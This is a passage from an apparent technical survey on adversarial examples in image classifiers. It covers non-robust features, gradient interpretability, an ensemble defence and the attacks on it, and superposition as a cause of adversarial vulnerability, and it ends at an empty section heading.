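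Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that teach a network nothing. PGD follows the gradient towards the target class, and on the way it may pick up real features of that class, such as the blue background of aeroplane pictures. Nakkiran's attack minimises

$$L(f, x', t) + \operatorname*{mean}_i L(f_i, x', y),$$

where $f$ is the network under attack, $t$ is the target class, and $f_1, \dots, f_{10}$ are ten other networks trained for the same task. The first term fools $f$, and the second keeps the other ten right. He then repeated the fixed-target experiment with both kinds of image. The table gives the results in per cent. "Shifted labels" means that an answer counts as right if it follows the dataset's wrong labelling, so that a real dog counts as a frog.

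| Perturbation | Transfer to a new network | Accuracy on true labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| PGD, L2 | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

His images fooled the original network at least 98.6 per cent of the time, but hardly ever fooled a new one. A network trained on the images learned to call dogs frogs, as a person would have.

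Nakkiran also made a dataset with no fragile features. Each image is entirely black or entirely white, with a little noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can resist changes of up to 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. A neural network was robust early in training, but after it had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 altered its answer on nearly every test image.

In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original group replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing the bugs in a network will not be enough. They added that Nakkiran's images support the link with transfer, since networks also learned nothing from the images that did not transfer. The reply is fair, but Nakkiran's table weakens one of its points. Engstrom and colleagues say that networks trained on their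 fixed-target images follow the fragile features more than the visible ones. In Nakkiran's repetition, that was true of the L2 images but not of the L-infinity ones.

A third objection is that a network trained on another network's mistakes partly recovers that network, because the mistakes carry information about it. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network briefly, to 63.1 per cent accuracy, and had it label all 50,000 training images. He then trained a new network on only the 18,768 images that the first had mislabelled, keeping the wrong labels and leaving the images unaltered. The new network reached 49.7 per cent accuracy on the test set. Wallace saw the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues as a special case of this effect, and thought its perturbations were unnecessary.

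Engstrom and colleagues replied that copying features is what they had in mind. If the first network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it will label a horse in a field as a frog, and a second network can learn the association from that mistake. The association helps on the test set only if green backgrounds really do go with frogs. They also pointed out that the labels on Nakkiran's images agree with the original network's answers just as well, yet a second network learns nothing useful from them, which is a good answer to the claim that consistent labels are enough. Still, after Wallace's result, learning from wrong labels is no longer surprising. The original experiment remains distinctive because the useful information fits into a change people can barely see.

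The formal definition held up less well than the experiments. Goh showed that mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one produces something that meets the definition of a useful non-robust feature, even though the mixture is not a fundamental feature. Nakkiran called the definition vacuous because, under it, every dataset has non-robust features. The authors conceded Goh's point but replied that the fixed-target experiment rules out such mixtures, because an attack would reverse only the useless part and the network would learn the useful part with the wrong label.

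### Features that work for one kind of training

All the networks in that debate learned from labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features are useful to networks that learn without labels. They used three training methods: matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They trained networks with each method on the robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10, then trained a linear classifier on the activations to see how much each network had learned about the classes.

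Li and colleagues divided each accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached on ordinary images, and took the worst result across the three methods and ordinary supervised training. Robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features 0.307. Adversarial examples transferred well between architectures trained on labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts particular to one way of training.

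They also doubted the robust dataset. Under AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, accuracy fell to 12.4 per cent for one network trained on such data and to 0.2 per cent for the worst of the four training methods. These accuracies are too low to call the features in that dataset robust in any strong sense.

The title overstates the results. Li and colleagues count a feature as real only if every training method can use it, but a feature that fails that test can still determine a particular classifier's output. Explaining an ordinary image classifier requires describing the features it uses, including shortcuts that no other kind of network would learn. The results are still evidence against the idea that non-robust features are a fixed property of the images that any learner would find.

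Other later work complicates the division into robust and non-robust features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that networks entangle the two. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a rival cause of adversarial examples, interference between features that share neurons. In support of the division, Tsilivis and Kempe approximated very wide networks with a simpler mathematical model in 2022 and found useful features in the data that people can't interpret, without training any network. This is weak evidence, since real networks may not use these features.

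### Whether people could ever understand them

Much of the evidence fits either view. Adversarial examples may transfer because networks share useful features, or because networks trained on the same task make the same mistakes. Adversarial training may reduce accuracy because it removes useful features, or because almost any restriction on training does. The fixed-target experiment is much harder to explain if adversarial examples are only bugs. Nakkiran showed that pure bugs exist, but he had to add a term to the loss to produce them, and standard PGD mostly finds examples that are not pure bugs.

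Some interpretability researchers conclude from this that networks rely on useful features that may never make sense to people. They think an undefended network might still be fully explainable, but probably not in terms people grasp intuitively. Ilyas and colleagues similarly argue that as long as models depend on non-robust features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model.

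The first half of the argument is sound, at least for image classifiers. The second half does not follow, because the experiments tested whether people can see the features, not whether they can understand them. The average in the toy problem is as fragile as a feature can be, yet it can be explained in one sentence. Networks can also learn from photographs with everything but the finest detail filtered out. Networks trained and tested on these images classify about half of ImageNet correctly, although the images look plain grey to people. Rescaling the contrast makes the detail visible, much as a thermal image does for infrared light, and people can learn to read thermal images.

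People may partly perceive these features. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images, and did well above chance on most of them. This is only weak evidence, because choosing a label from a list is far easier than explaining the choice. The paper leaves open whether people miss the features because their eyesight is too poor or because they cannot grasp patterns spread across a whole image. Better tools could make up for poor eyesight. An inability to grasp the patterns would be a more serious problem, but nobody has shown that it is the cause.

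An explanation made up only of familiar parts will be incomplete. If a researcher finds units that respond to floppy ears and proposes that an undefended network recognises dogs by their ears, that explanation may predict the network's answers on ordinary photographs very well. An attack with an L2 budget of 0.5 leaves the ears in place, yet it makes the ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Ilyas and colleagues misclassify every image. The explanation leaves out whatever the attack changed, and tests on ordinary photographs would not reveal the omission.

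It is hard to tell how much is missing, because the 43.7 per cent measures how well a network can do with fragile features when the visible ones mislead it, not how much an ordinary network depends on fragile features when both kinds agree. The adversarially trained network relied on fragile features much less and still got 90.8 per cent of unaltered images right, so the visible features would have been enough for most photographs.

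Ilyas and colleagues warn that methods which smooth an explanation, or favour patterns that people find natural, may hide features that the network uses. Some of the noise in a hard-to-read saliency map may accurately record what the network responds to. Researchers can instead train the network to stop using such features, and adversarially trained networks do tend to be easier to interpret. But an explanation of the retrained network does not explain the undefended network it replaced.

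## Whether robust models are easier to read, and readable models more robust

Adversarial training makes a network rely less on non-robust features. It also tends to make the network's gradients look more like the objects in the picture, a property researchers call perceptual alignment. Some have hoped that training a network to have readable gradients would make it robust, or that readable gradients could be a sign that a new defence works. There is much better evidence that robustness makes gradients readable than for the reverse.

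### What adversarial training does to gradients and features

The input gradient of an ordinary ImageNet classifier looks like noise when displayed as a picture. Tsipras and colleagues noticed in 2018 that the gradient of an adversarially trained classifier shows structures from the input photograph. But according to *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), alignment with human perception still needs a rigorous definition, and much of the evidence consists of pictures readers must judge by eye.

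Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, looked for the same effect in a network's activations. They altered a source image until its activations in the last hidden layer nearly matched those of a target image. Ilyas and colleagues used the same method to build their robust dataset. With an ordinary ResNet-50, the altered image still looked like the source. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50, it became a recognisable version of the target. This worked even when they started from random noise or when the target showed a kind of object missing from the training data.

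Engstrom and colleagues then limited how much the pixels could change. In the ordinary network, a small change to the source was enough to match the target's activations closely, but the robust network required changes much larger than those allowed in training. Unlike the pictures, this result is a measurement, and it suggests that two images must look alike to have similar activations in a robust network.

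They also altered images to maximise the activation of a single unit in that layer, a common way to find out what a unit responds to. On ordinary networks, this usually produces patterns that mean nothing to people. Researchers therefore add rules that favour natural-looking images, but then it is hard to tell how much of the result comes from the network. The robust network produced recognisable patterns without such rules. A given unit produced the same kind of pattern from different starting images, and that pattern also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most. For example, raising one unit's activation added stripes to whatever image they started from.

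Engstrom and colleagues trained their robust networks with an L2 budget of 3, which is about 2/255 per value if an attacker spreads it evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image. On ImageNet, robust training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 76.1 to 57.9 per cent and raised accuracy under 20 steps of PGD from 0.1 to 35.2 per cent. On nine groups of animals from ImageNet, it lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 98.0 to 92.4 per cent and raised accuracy under attack from 4.7 to 81.9 per cent. Using 100 steps made little difference. The visualisations were nearly as good on the full ImageNet as on the nine groups, although the robust network got almost two-thirds of the attacked ImageNet images wrong, so readable features evidently don't require high robust accuracy.

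### Alignment and distance to the boundary

Readability is hard to measure. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, measured how closely the gradient resembles the image itself. If $\Psi(x)$ is the score of the class that the network chose, the alignment is

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|\langle x, \nabla \Psi(x)\rangle|}{\|\nabla \Psi(x)\|}.$$

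The numerator multiplies the image by the gradient, value by value, and adds up the results. The denominator is the gradient's length, so only the gradient's direction affects the fraction.

In the simplest case, alignment equals robustness. Take a linear classifier with two classes and no constant term, which computes $\Psi(x) = \langle x, z\rangle$ and answers according to the sign. Its gradient is $z$ for every image. To change the answer, an attacker has to bring the score to zero, and the shortest way is to move straight along $z$. A move of length $r$ in that direction changes the score by $r\|z\|$, so the distance to the decision boundary is

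$$\rho(x) = \frac{|\langle x, z\rangle|}{\|z\|} = \alpha(x).$$

Suppose an image has two pixels with the values (3, 4). With weights (1, 0), the score is 3 and the weights have length 1, so the boundary is 3 away. With weights (3, 4), the score is 25 and the weights have length 5, so the boundary is 5 away. No other weights give a greater distance, because the weights (3, 4) point in the same direction as the image.

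If a constant is added to the score, the alignment no longer equals the distance to the boundary. For example, if the classifier with weights (3, 4) also subtracts 24, the score falls from 25 to 1 and the boundary is only 0.2 away. The gradient is unchanged, so the alignment is still 5. Even a two-pixel linear classifier can therefore have a perfectly aligned gradient and an adversarial example very close by.

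Deep networks are not linear and have constants in most layers. Etmann and colleagues trained MNIST and ImageNet networks with different degrees of robustness, and ran three attacks on 1,000 images per network to estimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example. On ImageNet, the networks with a greater median distance also had a higher median alignment. On MNIST, alignment rose with distance at first and then levelled off.

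The results were different for individual images. Within one MNIST network, images with higher alignment were also further from the boundary, but within an ImageNet network there was no visible correlation. Etmann and colleagues attribute this difference to how far ImageNet networks are from linear. A clear gradient for a particular photograph therefore does not indicate that the photograph is hard to attack, even if networks with clear gradients are more robust on average.

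Alignment is also an imperfect measure of readability. A black MNIST pixel has the value zero, so it adds nothing to the numerator, even where the gradient correctly shows that a missing stroke matters. Changing how colour is encoded also changes the alignment. A gradient that reproduced the photograph would have the highest possible alignment without showing which parts determined the model's answer.

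Srinivas and Bordt (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, propose a more general explanation, which is that gradients look meaningful when a network is more robust to changes that take an image off the data manifold than to changes along it. The data manifold is the thin surface that realistic images form within the space of all possible pixel combinations. Making a dog's ears a little longer keeps the image on this surface, while adding speckle takes it off.

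For example, suppose a score has a slope of 1 in one realistic direction and 0.1 in each of 10,000 unrealistic ones. The unrealistic slopes have a combined length of 0.1 × √10,000 = 10, ten times the realistic slope, so the gradient looks like noise. If training lowers each unrealistic slope to 0.001, their combined length falls to 0.1, and the gradient points almost entirely in the realistic direction.

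Srinivas and Bordt showed mathematically that this kind of robustness makes gradients lie roughly along the surface. They found this robustness in networks trained with PGD, random noise or a gradient penalty. Networks with more of it had gradients closer to those of generative models, which served as a stand-in for human perception. They also described excessive robustness, in which a network would ignore realistic changes as well and be unable to tell a cat from a dog.

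This explanation compares two sensitivities, but the distance to the boundary is what matters to an attacker. If every slope were ten times steeper and the lead over the next class stayed the same, the gradient would look the same, but the boundary would be about ten times closer.

### Training a network to have readable gradients

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2018), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks by Regularizing Their Input Gradients*, proposed a defence that penalises large gradients during training. Etmann and colleagues trained their networks with a penalty of this type, which changes the loss to

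$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\, \|\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\|_2^2.$$

A small change $\delta$ to the input raises the loss by about $\langle \nabla_x L, \delta\rangle$, which is at most $\epsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_2$ when $\delta$ has L2 norm at most $\epsilon$. Halving the gradient's length should therefore halve the largest possible increase in loss, as long as the loss is nearly linear over that distance.

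Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019) report in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* that Ross and Doshi-Velez's gradient penalty worked against FGSM, a targeted version of FGSM, and an attack that changes the pixels with the largest gradients. These attacks are a weak test, because gradient masking alone could make them fail. Ross and Doshi-Velez also found that the gradients were easier to interpret, though the penalty targets only their size. This suggests that one kind of training can improve both robustness and readability, but it does not show that readability makes a network robust.

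Noack and colleagues tested this more directly by training networks to copy readable gradients. Let $J(x)$ be the gradient of the correct class's score and $I(x)$ a target map for the same image. They minimised

$$L(\theta, x, y) - \lambda_d \cos\big(J(x), I(x)\big) + \lambda_m \|J(x)\|,$$

where the cosine is 1 if the gradient points in the same direction as the map. The best maps came from an adversarially trained network. To make them cleaner, Noack and colleagues averaged the gradient over 50 noisy copies of each image, a method called SmoothGrad, and erased the values close to the average. For comparison, they also used maps from an ordinary network and maps with their pixels randomly scrambled.

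The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in per cent. "Gradient penalty only" means a penalty on the gradients of all the class scores, without any map.

| Training | Unaltered | L2, 80/255 | L-infinity, 4/255 | L-infinity, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0 | 11.8 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Gradient penalty only | 85.4 | 59.0 | 32.3 | 2.5 |
| Maps from an ordinary network | 84.4 | 53.8 | 28.0 | 1.8 |
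| Scrambled maps from a robust network | 85.7 | 58.2 | 29.2 | 1.9 |
| Maps from a robust network | 85.7 | 63.7 | 46.6 | 14.3 |
| Adversarial, with an L2 budget of 80/255 | 90.3 | 75.1 | 59.4 | 25.4 |

Scrambling the maps lowered accuracy at 8/255 from 14.3 to 1.9 per cent, so their content clearly mattered. However, SmoothGrad had also cleaned up the ordinary network's maps, and these worked no better than scrambled ones. The benefit may therefore come from information about which features a robust network uses, rather than from readability itself.

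Noack and colleagues reply that their method does more than copy a robust network. Training on the robust network's maps without SmoothGrad gave only 8.2 per cent at 8/255. On MNIST, with an L-infinity budget of 0.3, the network trained on the maps reached 11.5 per cent, compared with 5.5 per cent for the network that supplied them. This supports their claim, although both figures are very low and the adversarial training had used L2 attacks.

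On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.2, accuracy was 9.3 per cent after ordinary training, 54.4 per cent after training with scrambled maps and 66.9 per cent with intact ones. Scrambled maps thus gave nearly four-fifths of the improvement that intact maps did, probably because the loss still penalised large gradients.

The attacks were moderately strong. Noack and colleagues ran 40 steps of PGD from three random starting points, but averaged the three results instead of counting an image as a failure if any run succeeded. They report no attack that works without gradients, which would have been a useful check because the networks were trained to have small gradients. The true accuracies are probably lower than those reported. Noack and colleagues also say that the method isn't a practical defence, since it needs an already robust network.

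In *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, Boopathy and colleagues (2020) aimed for stable explanations rather than readable ones. They argued that, with a suitable measure, an attack that changes the label must also change the network's saliency maps. They therefore trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the animal photographs from ImageNet to keep those maps the same under attack, and reported that they withstood large perturbations better than adversarially trained networks did. But a map can be stable without meaning anything to a person, so the robustness of these networks is weak evidence that readability improves robustness.

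### A defence that cited readable attacks as evidence

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) hypothesised the reverse connection, that if attacks on a model typically look interpretable to people, the model will also be robust. They built a defence to support this hypothesis.

The defence makes four copies of each image at resolutions from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4, and adds noise and small random shifts, partly to imitate the constant small movements of the eye. One network classifies the four copies together. Small classifiers attached to its inner layers also give predictions, because an attack that changes the last layer's output from "dog" to "car" often leaves earlier layers still responding to a dog.

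A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions. It first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, so that an overconfident layer can't dominate the result. Then, for each class, it subtracts the highest score any layer gave that class from all of the class's scores, and takes the third-highest result as the final score. This should limit what an attacker gains by fooling a single layer.

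Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined three such networks and, without adversarial training, reported robust accuracies of about 72 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 48 per cent on CIFAR-100 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. They used the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised defences. The leading networks at the time reached 73.7 and 42.7 per cent. The 72 per cent figure came from only 128 images, so its sampling error is about 8 points either way.

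Starting from a plain grey image and following the gradient towards "apple" produced something that looked like an apple, whereas an ordinary network produces noise. One attack turned a pear into two apples by drawing an edge down the middle, and another turned a white cloud into snow on a mountain. These attacks could change each pixel by up to 128/255, sixteen times the budget in the robustness test, so they show how the network responds to large changes but not whether a small change can fool it.

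Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that small changes to an image could fool the defended network. They first checked the original attack using a test designed by other researchers for this purpose. The test retrains the network's last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example within the allowed amount of change, then runs the attack. The attack found only 60 per cent of these examples. It missed the rest because the loss, when plotted, had sharp spikes, caused mostly by the defence's randomness.

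They then attacked a copy of the defence that used a plain average instead of CrossMax, and tried the resulting images on the original defence. The table gives the percentage accuracy as they added each improvement.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Attacking the copy without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
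| Averaging gradients over the randomness | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| Further tuning and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Better of this and a second attack | 10.9 | 13.6 |

The figures are averages over ten runs on 100 images. Zhang and colleagues trained a single network with the released code, because the larger versions were not public. They did not, therefore, test the combination for which 72 per cent was claimed, although it uses the same components. Their attack used only existing techniques.

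Zhang and colleagues' first version had wrongly reported accuracy near zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced the error to an attack that ran in up to 20 rounds. Each round measured its limit of 8/255 from the previous round's image instead of the original, so the total change could reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake and published the corrected figures above. They now recommend saving the attacked images and checking them with a separate program.

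Fort accepts that the defence has some vulnerability, but reports a preliminary accuracy above 20 per cent on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version. His result does not conflict with that of Zhang and colleagues, because he used a different attack and a different network. He also argues that some successful attacks within the budget change what people see. At a lecture, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of classes, and most people made the same mistakes as the network, taking a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. Two images are very little evidence, and Zhang and colleagues found only some of their own perturbations easy to interpret.

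### What a readable gradient is evidence of

A readable gradient is good evidence that people can recognise the changes to which a network is most sensitive, but poor evidence of how large a change the network can withstand. ME-Net, which Tramèr's group attacked in 2020, had readable gradients but little robustness. Noisy gradients are still a reason to doubt a new claim of robustness, because adversarially trained networks so regularly have readable ones.

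The gradient of a linear classifier's score is a complete explanation of the classifier because it lists the weights. In a deep network, the gradient describes only how the score responds to tiny changes around one image, so two networks can have the same gradient at that image but compute their answers differently.

The visualisations by Engstrom and colleagues come closer to an explanation because they connect a recognisable pattern to a single unit. If optimising a picture to raise a unit's activation adds stripes to any starting picture, stripes are probably part of what activates the unit. But this shows only what the unit responds to. To find out how the network uses the response, a researcher would have to intervene on the unit itself, as in activation patching.

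## Superposition and circuits in robust models

Units in ordinary networks are often harder to interpret than those Engstrom's group studied in a robust network. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so features must share dimensions. Some interpretability researchers suspect that superposition also makes networks easy to attack. If so, adversarial training might reduce superposition and thereby make a network both harder to fool and easier to interpret.

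### Storing more features than there are dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect in a network small enough to analyse. Its input $x$ is a list of $n$ features. Each feature is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $m$ numbers, where $m$ is smaller than $n$, and then tries to rebuild it:

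$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that represents feature $i$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $b$ is a list of constants that the network learns. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$, with more weight on some features than on others.

If the features are always active, the network stores the $m$ most important ones at right angles to each other and drops the rest. As the features become sparser, it also stores some of the others, in directions no longer at right angles. At first it arranges features in antipodal pairs, where the two features point in opposite directions.

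To see why this works, suppose a network has two features to represent but can store only one number. It can store $h = x_1 - x_2$, then read the first feature as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. If $x_1$ is 0.8 and $x_2$ is 0, the outputs are 0.8 and 0, both correct. If $x_1$ is 0.8 and $x_2$ is 0.5, $h$ is 0.3 and the outputs are 0.3 and 0, both wrong. When each feature is independently active a tenth of the time, both are active on only one input in a hundred. Storing the first feature alone would get the second wrong on one input in ten. If both features were always active, sharing the number would make every output wrong.

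Interference is the error that one feature causes in the reading of another. With five features spaced evenly around a circle in two dimensions, neighbours are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with a value of 1 makes each of its neighbours appear to have a value of 0.31. The network can learn a negative constant in $b$ that cancels readings of this size, but this also lowers the true readings. Without the ReLU, superposition has no net benefit, and a purely linear version of the network never used it.

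Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks may behave like noisy copies of much larger networks in which every feature has its own neuron. They also say it is very unclear which of their findings from toy models hold in real networks.

### Why interference helps an attacker

If each feature $i$ has activation $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1, the network's reading of feature $j$ is

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\, (v_j^\top v_i).$$

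This sum, the interference, stays small on ordinary inputs because most activations are zero and the rest do not systematically push in the same direction.

Suppose 100 features each overlap a target feature by 0.05, and each changes by 0.1. Each change moves the reading of the target by 0.005. If the changes have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the typical total is 0.005 × √100 = 0.05. An attacker who chooses every sign can move the reading by 0.005 × 100 = 0.5, whereas changing the target feature itself by 0.1 would move it by only 0.1. If the network has learned to subtract 0.1 from the reading, the random changes usually vanish, but 0.4 of the attacker's change remains.

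Goodfellow's linear explanation of adversarial examples uses the same arithmetic, with pixels in place of features, but the weights come from a different source. Under superposition, the 100 features may be unrelated to the target and overlap with it only because the network has too few dimensions to represent every feature separately. Ilyas's group instead argues that attacks exploit fragile patterns that do predict the label.

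An attacker who can change only pixels has to find changes that shift many features at once. However, false activations in one layer become inputs to the next, where the attacker can exploit interference again.

### The first evidence and the objections to it

Elhage's group also found preliminary evidence that toy models with more superposition are easier to attack. They measured superposition as the number of features per dimension,

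$$\frac{\|W\|_F^2}{m} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \|W_i\|^2.$$

A stored feature's direction has a length of about 1 and a dropped feature's has a length of about 0, so the sum roughly counts the stored features. Sixty stored features in 20 dimensions would give a value of 3 features per dimension.

One interpretability researcher raised several objections to this evidence, including that it was only a correlation. A network that stores more features gives an attacker more features to exploit, which could explain the vulnerability even if the overlap between features did no harm.

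Another objection was that the measure depends on the scale of the weights. In an ordinary ReLU classifier without bias terms, doubling a layer's weights quadruples the measure without changing any prediction. A reader pointed out that the toy model uses the same matrix to compress and to rebuild, so doubling it would make the outputs about four times too large. The reader added that a finer measure, which ignores scale, broadly agrees with this one. The critic accepted the point about the toy model, and both agreed that the measure does not work for other networks.

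Huang and colleagues found in 2022 that deep, narrow networks are more robust than shallow, wide ones. If narrow layers force more superposition, this result counts against the hypothesis that superposition makes networks less robust. A narrow layer does have to carry more information per neuron than a wide one to pass on the same amount. But if both networks have the same number of neurons and learn the same features, the narrow one may not need more superposition. Deep and shallow networks also differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

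### Intervening in toy models

Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis of Goodfire, an interpretability company, went beyond correlation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They used toy models with 100 equally important features and 20 dimensions. They first repeated the original experiment, using the attack Elhage's group had derived from the weights, and found a correlation of about 0.99 between features per dimension and vulnerability.

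Their main experiments used a one-step gradient attack with an L2 budget of 10 per cent of the average input's length. They trained 30 models on data of different sparsity, from features that were always active to features active a tenth of the time. Sparser data produced more superposition, and models with more superposition were more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped markedly when features were in antipodal pairs.

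Gorton and Lewis changed superposition by changing sparsity, which also changed the data on which they tested each model. They argue that this should work against their result, because sparser inputs activate fewer outputs and so give an attacker less to exploit. The critic's first objection still has some force, since the models with more superposition also stored more features.

They then reversed the experiment, training new models on an equal mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these models were less vulnerable and stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary models. In the pair they examined most closely, average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary model as in the robust one. Robust models also resisted attack better than their superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that the arrangement of features matters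 as well as their number, which would also account for the dip.

The main weakness is the use of a one-step attack, which is a poor test of a model trained against the same attack, as Mądry's group found with FGSM. The risk of a misleading result is smaller here because the toy model has only one nonlinear step, but a stronger attack would have been an easy check.

### Robust image classifiers under a sparse autoencoder

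Nobody can count features per dimension in a real network, because nobody has a list of its features. Gorton and Lewis used SAEs as an indirect measure. In the usual design, an SAE computes a longer list $z$ from a layer's activations $a$ and rebuilds the activations from it:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, a + b), \qquad \hat a = \sum_i z_i d_i.$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction in the SAE's dictionary, which researchers hope corresponds to one of the network's features. A common training loss is

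$$\|a - \hat a\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|,$$

where the second term keeps most of $z$ at zero. Another kind, the TopK SAE, keeps only the $k$ largest values of $z$. If a layer packs in more features, more of them should be active on each input, and an SAE that may use only 16 of them should rebuild the activations less accurately.

Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on four versions of ResNet18, an image classifier. One was trained normally on ImageNet, and the other three were trained adversarially with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. Whether they used 8, 16 or 32 active features, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation other than reduced superposition. Another possible explanation is that a robust network ignores much of the fine detail in a picture, so its activations may vary in fewer ways. Simpler activations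 are easier to reconstruct even if the remaining features overlap just as much.

They also counted the active SAE features on 100,000 ordinary images and on attacked versions. In the last of the four stages, the average rose from 126 to 351 under PGD but only to 128 under FGSM. They had predicted a rise on the hypothesis that attacks work by activating many interfering features. In the stage before, the averages were 73 for ordinary images, 75 under FGSM and 101 under PGD. But an SAE trained on ordinary activations may need more features to describe any unusual input, so the count could rise even if interference played no part in the attack.

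Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they cannot control superposition in a real network. They could make ResNet18 more robust and look for signs of less superposition, but they could not reduce superposition and see whether robustness followed. They therefore cannot estimate how much of a real network's vulnerability comes from superposition. They argue that if superposition is the main cause, some loss of ability is unavoidable, because a robust network has to give up the extra capacity that superposition provides.

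### Predicting the attack from the overlaps

An explanation of adversarial examples should predict what the attack will look like. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, using an artificial task with $k$ classes. Each input contains some evidence for every class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network must compress the evidence into $m$ numbers before it scores the classes. The researchers can recompute the correct answer after an attack, so they count only attacks that change the network's answer but not the correct one.

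To move the answer from class $s$ to class $t$, the best perturbation within an L2 budget satisfies

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_t - w_s),$$

where $W_e$ compresses the input, and $w_s$ and $w_t$ are the directions along which the network reads the two classes. If every class has a dimension of its own, only the evidence for $s$ and $t$ needs to change, and enough of that change makes $t$ the correct answer. If directions overlap, the attacker can also use the evidence for unrelated classes.

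PGD found perturbations very close to this prediction, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, while random directions had a similarity of zero. The close match is unsurprising because the network is linear, so the predicted direction is the gradient of the difference between the two scores, and PGD follows gradients. An independent replication found an equally close match in networks with a dimension for every class, although the attacks on those networks failed.

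The failed attacks are better evidence. Stevinson and colleagues found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts when the network had as many dimensions as classes. In the replication, the robust accuracy of a network with two dimensions fell from 100 per cent with two classes to 80 per cent with four, 50 per cent with six and 19 per cent with eight. Some of this decline may come from the number of classes itself, since the attacker has more wrong answers to aim for.

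Superposition may also explain why attacks transfer between networks. If one network's directions are a rotated copy of another's, the same perturbation is optimal against both. Stevinson and colleagues varied how strongly evidence for different classes occurred together. When the evidence was independent, each network arranged its classes differently, and 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When they linked the classes in pairs, 33 per cent transferred. When they linked all the classes in a ring, almost every network learned the same arrangement, and 98 per cent transferred.

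They then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the final scores. In one attack that turned a truck into a car, the score for "ship" rose and the score for "horse" fell, as expected from the overlaps between the class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects on uninvolved classes was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, and 0.16 when it had ten. Part of the high correlation is automatic, because with two dimensions only two numbers determine all ten scores. A successful attack has to move those numbers roughly from "truck" towards "car", which also changes the other scores. The narrow layer also reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 89 to 59 per cent.

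Most CIFAR-10 classifiers have no such layer and have far more dimensions than classes. Stevinson and colleagues found that weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, can have a similar effect by confining the activations to a few dimensions. With the strongest penalty, six dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation, and the correlation was 0.79. With the weakest, it took 29 dimensions, and the correlation was 0.14. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are still very easy to attack, so overlap between class directions in the last layer is unlikely to be the main reason. Overlap between features in earlier layers might be, but this experiment did not measure it. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, but not necessary.

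### Networks that gain features when they become robust

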